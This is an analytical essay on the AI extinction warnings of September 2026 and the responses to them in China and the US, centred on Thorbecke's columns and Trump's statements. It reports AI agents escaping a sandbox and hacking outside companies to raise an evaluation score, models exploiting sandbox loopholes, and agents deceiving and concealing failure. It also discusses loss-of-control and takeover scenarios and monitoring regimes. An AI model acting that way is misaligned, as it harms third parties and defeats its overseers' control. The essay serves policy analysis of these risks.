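# China and the sceptical responses to the AI extinction warnings of September 2026

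## The warnings of September 2026 and the terms needed to follow the dispute

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said publicly that artificial intelligence could kill everyone, perhaps within ten years. That same week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and leading figures at three rival companies agreed with him the same day. People had warned of AI catastrophe for years, but these warnings came from staff who work with models the public has not yet seen. They also came seven weeks after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that its AI systems had broken into other companies' computers.

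The warnings also met with considerable disbelief. President Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Independent American critics doubted the evidence or the companies' motives. In China the Foreign Ministry, the state press, the minister of state security and the chairman of the technology company Huawei all responded, though not all dismissively. The September warnings made different claims, so how sound each response is depends on which warning it addressed.

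### Six terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. It brought large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to fix a faulty program will read the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail, without anyone approving each step. Companies test agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. To find out how well a model can break into computers, a developer might let it attack dummy machines that are cut off from the internet.

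*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, if an agent had copied itself onto thousands of strangers' computers, switching off the original would leave the copies running. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that makes the next AI more capable, so that each advance helps produce the next. The usual example is a model that finds a better way to train its successor, which then finds a better way to train its own.

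An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes such models. Nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Open weights therefore come up whenever people argue about whether a slowdown could last.

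### July: an intrusion and an open letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sandbox, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm. The agents broke in to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of speed, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

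The intrusion is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because it actually happened and the company whose agents did it described it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) granted that it injured no one and did very little economic damage, and added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents. By the definition above, it was a failed sandbox and at most a brief loss of control, since OpenAI's staff could still halt work on their models and did. It shows that capable agents, given a narrow goal, can attack third parties without being told to. Several further steps separate such an attack from human extinction, and most of the September dispute was about those steps.

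On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it after one day (Nolan, 2026), and Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders also signed.

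The signatories made a modest request. In the key sentence, which the policy analysts Fist and Khan quoted, they asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" here refers to recursive self-improvement. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, and they left open whether it would. Altman was no firmer in a podcast interview after the breach: "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

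The warnings became stronger over the next six weeks. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, then released the model on 3 September. At about the same time, Pachocki wrote in a blog post, "An Alien Mind", that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and monitoring means noticing when it does not.

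### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text (The Washington Times, 2026). He announced his departure on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", a line the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

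The most widely repeated sentence appeared the next day in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people who make the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by around the end of 2030. He insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". He also said that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

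This is primarily a statement about what AI developers believe. Resignations with a warning attached are not new in the industry, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, though most earlier ones were aimed at OpenAI. This time, two current Anthropic employees backed Coxon within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He credited the company with a sincere effort, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are), wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

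This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is justified. Hubinger gave the figure as a personal judgement and did not derive it from data. The editors at Axios thought it reckless not to take the researchers seriously, but still told readers that warnings this vague were "impossible to validate or appraise". Such numbers also vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, but these were for "AI catastrophe", which can include many outcomes that leave most people alive.

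Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, TechSpot reported, and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. On his view, nearly all of the danger lies in systems that do not exist yet, so his figure of ten per cent over ten years does not mean a risk of about one per cent a year starting now. The argument, roughly, has four steps: AI takes over more and more of AI research; progress speeds up until some system is far more capable than its makers; nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system has the aims they intend; and a system with other aims could get rid of people or let them die in pursuit of those aims. Sceptics can dispute any of these steps, and it matters which one they dispute.

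### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Its central sentence is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wrote that this recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that if left unchecked it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion. He thought the agents had behaved badly enough that they could have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable.

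From this he drew the forecast that made the headlines. In six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, with worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without guardrails. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) led with the near end of that range, "as little as six months". The essay presents the forecast as a worry ("it's my worry") about what such agents could do if someone built them and failed to contain them. The forecast is about computers and money, and nobody can check it yet because the period he named runs from March to September 2027.

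The remedy has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
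3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for other companies. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but the promise itself had to come from an agreement among companies, which did not exist. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so. The plan did not specify how much time would be enough.

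Amodei would use the delay to study current models, which misbehave in instructive ways. An extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could in his view greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. The delay is worth a lot if alignment research makes good progress in those two years, but little if the problem turns out to be much harder than that or if competitors use the time to catch up. Amodei acknowledged the limit set by competition, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones.

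Support came quickly after publication, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication. Anthropic is a large customer of Musk's data centres. Altman agreed at half past twelve and said that OpenAI, too, would let in outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, wrote at seven in the evening that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". None of the three named a rate or a date. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a law that would let the government block unsafe frontier models, and for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China.

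In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them. He also objected to treating AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. If he is right, a figure like Hubinger's is an estimate of the risk under current practices, and it should change if those practices do.

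### Three claims, and the question of motive

Commentators soon ran all of this together as "AI doom". It contains three separate claims:

1. AI could kill everyone.
2. This could happen within about a decade.
3. Development should therefore slow.

Anyone who denies that AI could ever kill everyone must also deny that it could do so by 2036, but otherwise a person can easily accept one claim and reject another. Someone can think extinction is possible but a century away, or accept Hubinger's ten per cent and still oppose a slowdown because less careful developers would take the lead. Someone else can find extinction far-fetched and still want a slowdown because a hijacked internet would be reason enough. Fist and Khan asked separately how seriously to take recursive self-improvement and whether it justifies slowing down.

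The people who gave the warnings did not all defend the same claims. Coxon and Hubinger addressed whether AI could cause extinction and when. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon never said what anyone was supposed to do about it, which is a fair complaint but not an argument against the danger. Amodei mainly argued for a slowdown, and he based his case on events he expected much sooner than extinction. Refuting the ten per cent estimate therefore does not answer Amodei, and Hubinger's estimate could still be right even if a slowdown were unworkable. The word "could" also matters, because an estimate a little above ten per cent leaves a nearly ninety per cent chance that extinction does not happen, so "AI will not kill us all" does not contradict it.

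Many critics questioned the companies' motives instead of addressing the three claims. On the day the essay appeared, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source" and to concentrate power in Anthropic. Others said the companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that only the largest firms could comply with. This suspicion has some basis, since Heck's proposals would bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, and a ban on chip sales would hold back its Chinese rivals in particular. The charge about open source is weaker. In July, as Willison recorded, Amodei had said that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", though he wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company's interest in the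 outcome is a good reason to discount what it says about its own product and to read its draft laws carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the agents of 2027 will be able to do what Amodei fears.

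## Catherine Thorbecke's column "What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?"

Amodei treats China in his plan mainly as a competitor whose progress limits how far American companies can slow down. Catherine Thorbecke, who covers Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, asked what would happen if China had an accident of its own. Newsday printed her column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), on 1 October. The Singapore broadcaster CNA carried it on 2 October, The Korea Times on 6 October, and The Korea Herald on 7 October under the headline "What if Chinese AI goes rogue?"

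Thorbecke begins by saying she has tried to reject "cultlike deference" toward all-powerful computer systems and the "inevitability rhetoric" that if Silicon Valley does not build them, someone else, probably China, will. But she writes that recent incidents in the United States had reopened the argument about letting AI systems act by themselves, and that the prospect of lost jobs or hacked infrastructure was making it harder for China to dismiss the alarm as "a distinctly American obsession". She adds that Anthropic warned investors of "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its share sale. Such a warning is poor marketing, which counts a little against the suspicion of hype, although companies list all sorts of risks in a prospectus so that investors cannot sue them later.

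Thorbecke does not assess whether AI could kill everyone, or when. She reports Coxon's "kill us all" without saying whether she believes it, and she gives the date loosely as within a decade, where Coxon had written of the end of 2030. Her concern is a smaller and nearer danger, that agents will do damage nobody ordered. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese companies compete fiercely and are investing heavily in agents.
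2. If agents are inherently riskier than other AI, Chinese agents will misbehave as American ones have.
3. Speeding up is therefore the wrong answer in both countries.
4. A government channel for reporting AI incidents helps only after something has gone wrong.
5. Companies and researchers in the two countries should exchange information directly.
6. China already regulates AI heavily, so American legislators can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing.

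### Whether Chinese agents will misbehave too

Thorbecke illustrates the intensity of Chinese competition with a count by Bloomberg Intelligence, which found nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Competition on that scale, she writes, makes even Silicon Valley's pace "seem muted". The count shows how crowded the market is but doesn't measure how capable the models are. It rises with every small model built to answer questions about tax returns, although such a model adds almost nothing to the danger Amodei described, which requires a system near the frontier. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay in China Focus, put the number of labs at the frontier at only about two dozen across both countries.

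The large number of developers does make at least one serious agent incident very likely, even if each company is fairly careful. If, for illustration, 1,000 developers each had an independent one-in-200 chance of such an incident in a given year, the probability of at least one would be above 99 per cent. But the number of developers has no bearing on how bad the worst incident would be.

Her evidence on agents is weaker. She says the Chinese industry has been putting "significantly more resources" into them, but she gives no sum and does not say whether she means more than before or more than American companies. She also mentions the short-lived craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent that many Chinese people without technical training tried. The craze is relevant because it shows that agents could spread quickly among the public there, but it is not evidence about investment.

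The second step is the best-supported part of Thorbecke's case, though it depends on agents really being riskier. July's intrusion is a reason to think they are, since OpenAI's agents had a narrow goal, tools to pursue it and a sandbox with a vulnerability. None of these is unique to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, had argued in May that Chinese models would probably soon have comparable capabilities and "pose comparable risks".

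Thorbecke wrote that it was "likely only a matter of time" before Chinese AI tools behaved in concerning ways, but there was evidence that some already had. In her next paragraph she cited both a DeepSeek paper that calls agent behaviour potentially "untrustworthy" and a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox. Two days before her column, The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) had reported that agents running on Chinese models had learnt to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure.

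If she meant an incident outside the laboratory, her forecast was met fifteen days later. On 16 October the internet company Tencent acknowledged that agents it used for testing had browsed the web in unintended ways, apparently the first such admission by a major Chinese company, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). This was a modest success, because she gave no date and the forecast was easy to meet. Tencent's admission does little to test her more serious prediction, at the end of the column, that "more concerning scenarios" will emerge from China if Chinese systems are only months behind American ones and the country's push for agents succeeds.

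Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), published three weeks before the column, called the word "rogue" one of those "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" that suit clickbait headlines and obscure important issues. The complaint has some force here, because in each of these cases a company chose the task, supplied the tools and built the sandbox, and "rogue" draws attention away from those choices. But Thorbecke's argument does not depend on the agents having intentions. It works equally well if "goes rogue" means only that an agent does something harmful that its operators neither wanted nor foresaw.

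She concludes from this that accelerating the race is wrong "on both sides of the Pacific". She is answering Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who had suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel the risks Americans were describing. Her conclusion also depends on her unargued assumption that a company moving faster has less time to find and fix faults before it releases a model. The assumption is plausible, and Amodei argued for it at length. But it supports only the claim that the countries shouldn't speed up, which is weaker than the claim that they should slow down. The Korea Times' editors missed this difference when they summarised the column as arguing that the two countries "should slow the race".

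### "China will build it anyway"

In the United States, AI companies use the claim Thorbecke rejects in her first sentence to explain why they keep building systems they themselves call dangerous, and legislators use it to explain why they have not regulated those companies. The argument assumes that Chinese labs will build very powerful AI whatever American labs do, and that the world will be worse off if Chinese labs build it first. Those who make the argument conclude that American labs should not slow down and that Congress should not force them to.

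Many people who favour cooperation accept the first premise. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* takes it as given that China will "inevitably develop advanced AI", even if it stays behind the United States, and still recommends working with Beijing on shared risks while competing with it. Others doubt that the two countries are racing towards the same goal. A speaker in the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* said that American companies are betting on artificial general intelligence, a system able to do virtually anything a person can do at a computer, and that China's approach is "quite different". Thorbecke cannot use that reply, because she cites the researcher Zilan Qian's view that China is further along with recursive self-improvement than many in the West realise.

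Thorbecke has given three answers of her own in several columns. She gave the first on 10 September in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). She wrote that the fiercest pressure on Silicon Valley's leaders since ChatGPT arrived has come from one another, although they often say that China leaves them no choice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, likewise describes "dual AI races" in which all the American and Chinese labs compete fiercely.

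This is a good point about motive, and it weakens the conclusion. If most of the pressure is domestic, a law binding every American lab could relieve much of it, and the United States would lose its lead only if the labs slowed for longer than the lead lasts. That is close to Amodei's own view of how far democracies can slow down. The point does not refute either premise, however, because even if OpenAI is racing only Anthropic today, a Chinese lab could still overtake both if they stopped.

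Her second answer is implicit in the headline of the October column. The second premise assumes that whoever builds the system will control it. If the danger is loss of control, a Chinese lab that builds such a system first has not won anything, and China may be the first country to suffer. Thorbecke points out that President Xi Jinping has said AI "must be kept under human control", and she sees a "narrowing window" for cooperation in his interest in maintaining order. On this reasoning, Beijing has selfish reasons to take the danger seriously, and Washington can believe that without trusting Beijing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom she quotes, similarly argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that self-interest will drive each side's decisions about safety.

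This answer also counts against American restraint if the Americans act alone. The Carnegie Endowment observed that someone could misuse a model to cause catastrophe anywhere, whether its makers were in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The same is true of accidents. A law that made every American lab perfectly safe would still leave Americans exposed to an accident in China, and the less careful Chinese labs are, the less such a law would achieve. Thorbecke reported a figure from the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. The prospect of rogue Chinese AI is therefore a strong argument for an agreement between the two countries. The case for the United States to go first also depends on the fact that American AI agents had already broken into other people's computers, a problem American rules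 could address.

Thorbecke's opponents are strongest on whether an agreement is possible. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before September's Trump–Xi summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He recommended a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls, the American limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He thought nothing else would change Beijing's calculations.

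Thorbecke wants the talks kept entirely separate from the economic contest, and wrote on 10 September that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She cited a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. If officials in Beijing believe this, more pressure on chips will confirm their belief.

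McGuire and Thorbecke can both find support in the first official talks, held in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. McGuire could take this as proof that chips are the leverage that matters, and Thorbecke as proof that nobody will discuss safety while chips are also up for discussion. A single failed meeting does not settle which of them is right. The answer matters because her reply to "China will build it anyway" is much stronger if China will also agree to be careful.

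### China's rules as an answer to Washington

In her third answer, which is one sentence long, she writes that China has "burdensome regulations" on AI and that American legislators who hold the country up as "the boogeyman" can no longer convincingly justify doing nothing. She doesn't name any of the regulations. Madeline Carr had made a similar point two days earlier in *As US tech leaders call for rules on AI, China already has them* (2026). In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, discussed Chinese rules that require companies to test models before deployment and to label AI-generated content.

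A rule can be burdensome without addressing loss of control. Thorbecke wrote in September that earlier Chinese regulation "emphasized political controls", and that with the rise of agents the concern had moved from what systems can say to what they can do. A test for forbidden political content will not show whether an agent can escape its sandbox. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, covers AI exceeding human control, but it is guidance rather than a rule. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for "some of the same risks" that the Anthropic researchers described. This suggests that senior officials are interested, but it doesn't establish how much companies are required to do.

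How much this weakens her argument depends on which excuse the lawmakers are making. One excuse is that rules would slow American companies and let China win the race. The content of China's rules hardly matters in answering that excuse, because a political test takes up staff and delays a release just as a safety test does. If Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under such rules, American ones could presumably manage some regulation too. Thorbecke's case would be stronger with an estimate of how much staff and time compliance takes in China, but the logic is sound.

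The other excuse is that American safety rules are pointless because China will build something unsafe regardless. To rebut this, Thorbecke would need to point to Chinese rules that reduce the risk of loss of control, and rules about political content do not. She treats the two excuses as one, which makes her sentence sound more decisive than it is. It also doesn't specify what Congress should pass. In mid-September she had been more specific, asking policymakers to demand "maximum transparency" from the companies about the risks they were already seeing, rather than disclosures months after an incident.

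### Hotlines and direct contact

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke calls it "inherently retroactive" and notes that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair. A channel used only after an incident can still help with prevention, as an example in her own September column shows. She quoted Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who sometimes wonders what would have happened if nobody had disclosed the attack on his company. The disclosure came after the damage, but it helped bring about Amodei's call for a slowdown.

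Thorbecke also wants companies and researchers to "exchange information more directly", partly because regulators may struggle to keep up with the technical knowledge. The failure in Geneva supports her argument, since two groups of engineers would at least have come to discuss the same subject. Her main example is from September, when security researchers in California showed how an attacker could use AI to take over accounts on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. They told Tencent, and its engineers quickly fixed the flaws.

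The WeChat case was unusually easy because the flaw was in Tencent's own product, Tencent had good reason to want it fixed, and the researchers were not its competitors. A lab that tells a foreign rival how its own unreleased model escaped from a sandbox gains much less, reveals how capable the model is, and may give regulators at home a reason to step in. A company might still share this information if its rivals did the same, but the WeChat case offers no evidence that they would.

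Diplomats call meetings between non-governmental experts "Track 2", or "Track 1.5" if officials attend in a private capacity. Concordia AI counted a dozen such dialogues between China and the West since 2023. Thorbecke thinks there should be many more, and even after these she points to "how little visibility each side has" into what the other is building. Twelve may be too few, or the people who attend may not know what the labs' newest models can do, or may not be allowed to say. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* noted that the AI safety community expects far more from a deal with China than former negotiators do.

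Visits can also serve other purposes. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, one of a group of foreign visitors found the Chinese technicians eager to exchange technical knowledge. The Beijing News, covering the same trip, quoted an anonymous source who called it "a good opportunity to spread the influence" of Chinese models overseas. That seems acceptable in return for a useful conversation, as long as the visitors are aware of it.

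A more serious objection, raised in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), is that safety technology is often dual use. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also a better product or weapon. RAND also describes a precedent for sharing such technology anyway. During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action link technology, which prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. It helped that the two governments had dealt with each other before. Cooperation proved harder with China and Pakistan, which lacked that history with the United States, even though the circumstances otherwise favoured it.

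This supports Thorbecke's case for starting early, before there is anything urgent to share. The dual-use objection is also weaker against her proposal than against most, because she mainly asks for warnings about what agents have done and what threats are emerging. Engineers can usually describe how an agent failed without revealing how to fix it, though a detailed enough account of an escape would help someone reproduce it.

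### How her position moved between September and late October

In mid-September, two weeks before the October column, Thorbecke had been more sceptical about rogue AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) opens by setting aside "rogue artificial intelligence agents supposedly killing us all". Beijing's more immediate nightmare, she wrote, was people using the technology to tear society apart. She dismissed "pace the frontier" as an "incredibly hollow phrase" and considered vague calls to slow down a "remarkably feeble response" from anyone who really feared the end of humanity. She thought American companies should spend less on trying to build "a machine God" and more on preventing abuse of their products.

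Some of Thorbecke's criticism was unfair to Amodei. She credited him with the phrase, though the lab employees' letter had used it in July. The charge of vagueness applies to his timetable but not to his plan for outside evaluators. She did agree with him that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

By 1 October Thorbecke was writing about the agents she had mentioned only to set aside in September, and she had replaced "supposedly" with "a matter of time". She did not explain the change, and the break-in at Hugging Face cannot account for it, because it happened two months before her September column. The evidence she added in October was mostly Chinese: Framework 3.0, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, and reports of deceptive behaviour by agents built on Chinese models. She also shifted her attention from people who misuse AI to AI that acts without anyone's instruction.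 These problems need different defences, because a company can refuse a criminal's request, but refusing requests does not stop its own agent from acting without one.

Her proposed remedy hardly changed. On 10 September she called transparency "the obvious place to start", and in mid-September and October she asked for channels between researchers and companies. She never joined the call for a slowdown. Someone who shares Hubinger's fears would find her remedy inadequate, because knowing that a rival is close to building an uncontrollable system does not stop the rival. But nobody can verify a slowdown without this kind of openness, which is why Amodei put outside evaluators first in his own plan. Her proposal would therefore be useful to people who want a slowdown, and many others would find it acceptable.

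After Tencent's admission, Thorbecke returned to the subject in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* (2026), which The Straits Times printed on 21 October. Researchers had found agents on Tencent's cloud platform trying to learn which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Thorbecke reminded readers of her forecast and put "rogue" in quotation marks. She granted that the episode might sound far from "our Terminator nightmares", but counted it as the latest warning shot from systems that behave in ways people cannot anticipate or control. She argued that AI companies should invest more in discovering, tracking and, above all, disclosing what their agents do.

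## Sceptics in the United States: the White House and independent critics

Thorbecke came to worry about rogue agents within about two weeks. President Trump's public position on AI risk also shifted during the autumn, though less than his angriest remarks suggest. His opinion mattered more than any columnist's because a law to slow AI development would need either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

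### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump first responded on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also quotes him as saying "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that" and complaining that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He granted that some regulation was necessary but named none, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

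"Things that won't happen" denies the danger, while "Whoever wins AI wins" is an objection to slowing down that even someone who thought the danger was real could make. This objection assumes that the winner keeps control of what it builds, which Coxon and Hubinger doubted.

On Monday Trump dropped his earlier qualifications and, in six posts on his social network, Truth Social, called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and himself the "Hoax Buster". In one of the posts collected in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he wrote that it was "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam". He also accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured thousands of executives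 and investors that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

Trump called the fear a hoax, which implies that the people spreading it know it is false. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who left his job over it, or of Hubinger and Marks, who publicly backed him while still working for the company he was criticising. Trump also chose a version of the fear that is easy to ridicule. He wrote about robots marching into cities, whereas Amodei had written about a network of hijacked computers.

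Trump undercut his other posts when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) pointed out that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. If all the danger were a hoax, there would have been nothing to stop. Perhaps Trump believes that AI could be misused or cause accidents, but not that it could take over. That position would be consistent, and it is closer to what he said later.

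By the end of the month he was willing to sign something. On 29 September he and six executives, including Amodei, Huang and Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies with frontier models:

1. Staff monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release.
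2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

Two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump signed an accord that treats misaligned and intruding models as a practical problem. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. It created no legal duty, and its four layers do not oblige anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The signatories accepted that it might eventually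 make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump also promised a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

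Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Later statements are easy to misread because federal agencies now use the term for AI in general, whereas Coxon and Hubinger use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, which does not exist yet. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October is therefore a task force on AI, and its name does not imply that he accepted claims about machines that outthink people. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, which suggests that Trump saw AI at least partly as a security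 matter.

In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

In his first answer in Doonbeg, on 13 September, Trump said that guardrails were possible. In his hoax posts the next day, he wrote as though there were nothing to manage. By the time of these remarks in November, he had more or less returned to his earlier position, with an accord and a task force added.

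Throughout, Trump opposed any rule that might make the United States lose its lead. On the day of the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In October the government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opened with the words "America is in a race". Amodei wants to stay ahead too, and wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he would give up some of the lead for safety, while Trump wants to keep all of it. Trump's position would be reasonable if the danger were small, but none of these remarks explains how OpenAI's agents got out in July or why more capable ones would stay in.

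### David Sacks: slow down by yourselves

David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who advises Trump on AI, made a more developed case, partly about motive. Basu reported that Sacks had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and that he and his co-hosts suggested the September backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and with competition from open-source AI. Some coordination was public, since more than a thousand AI workers had signed the same letter in July, but that doesn't show whether their beliefs were true.

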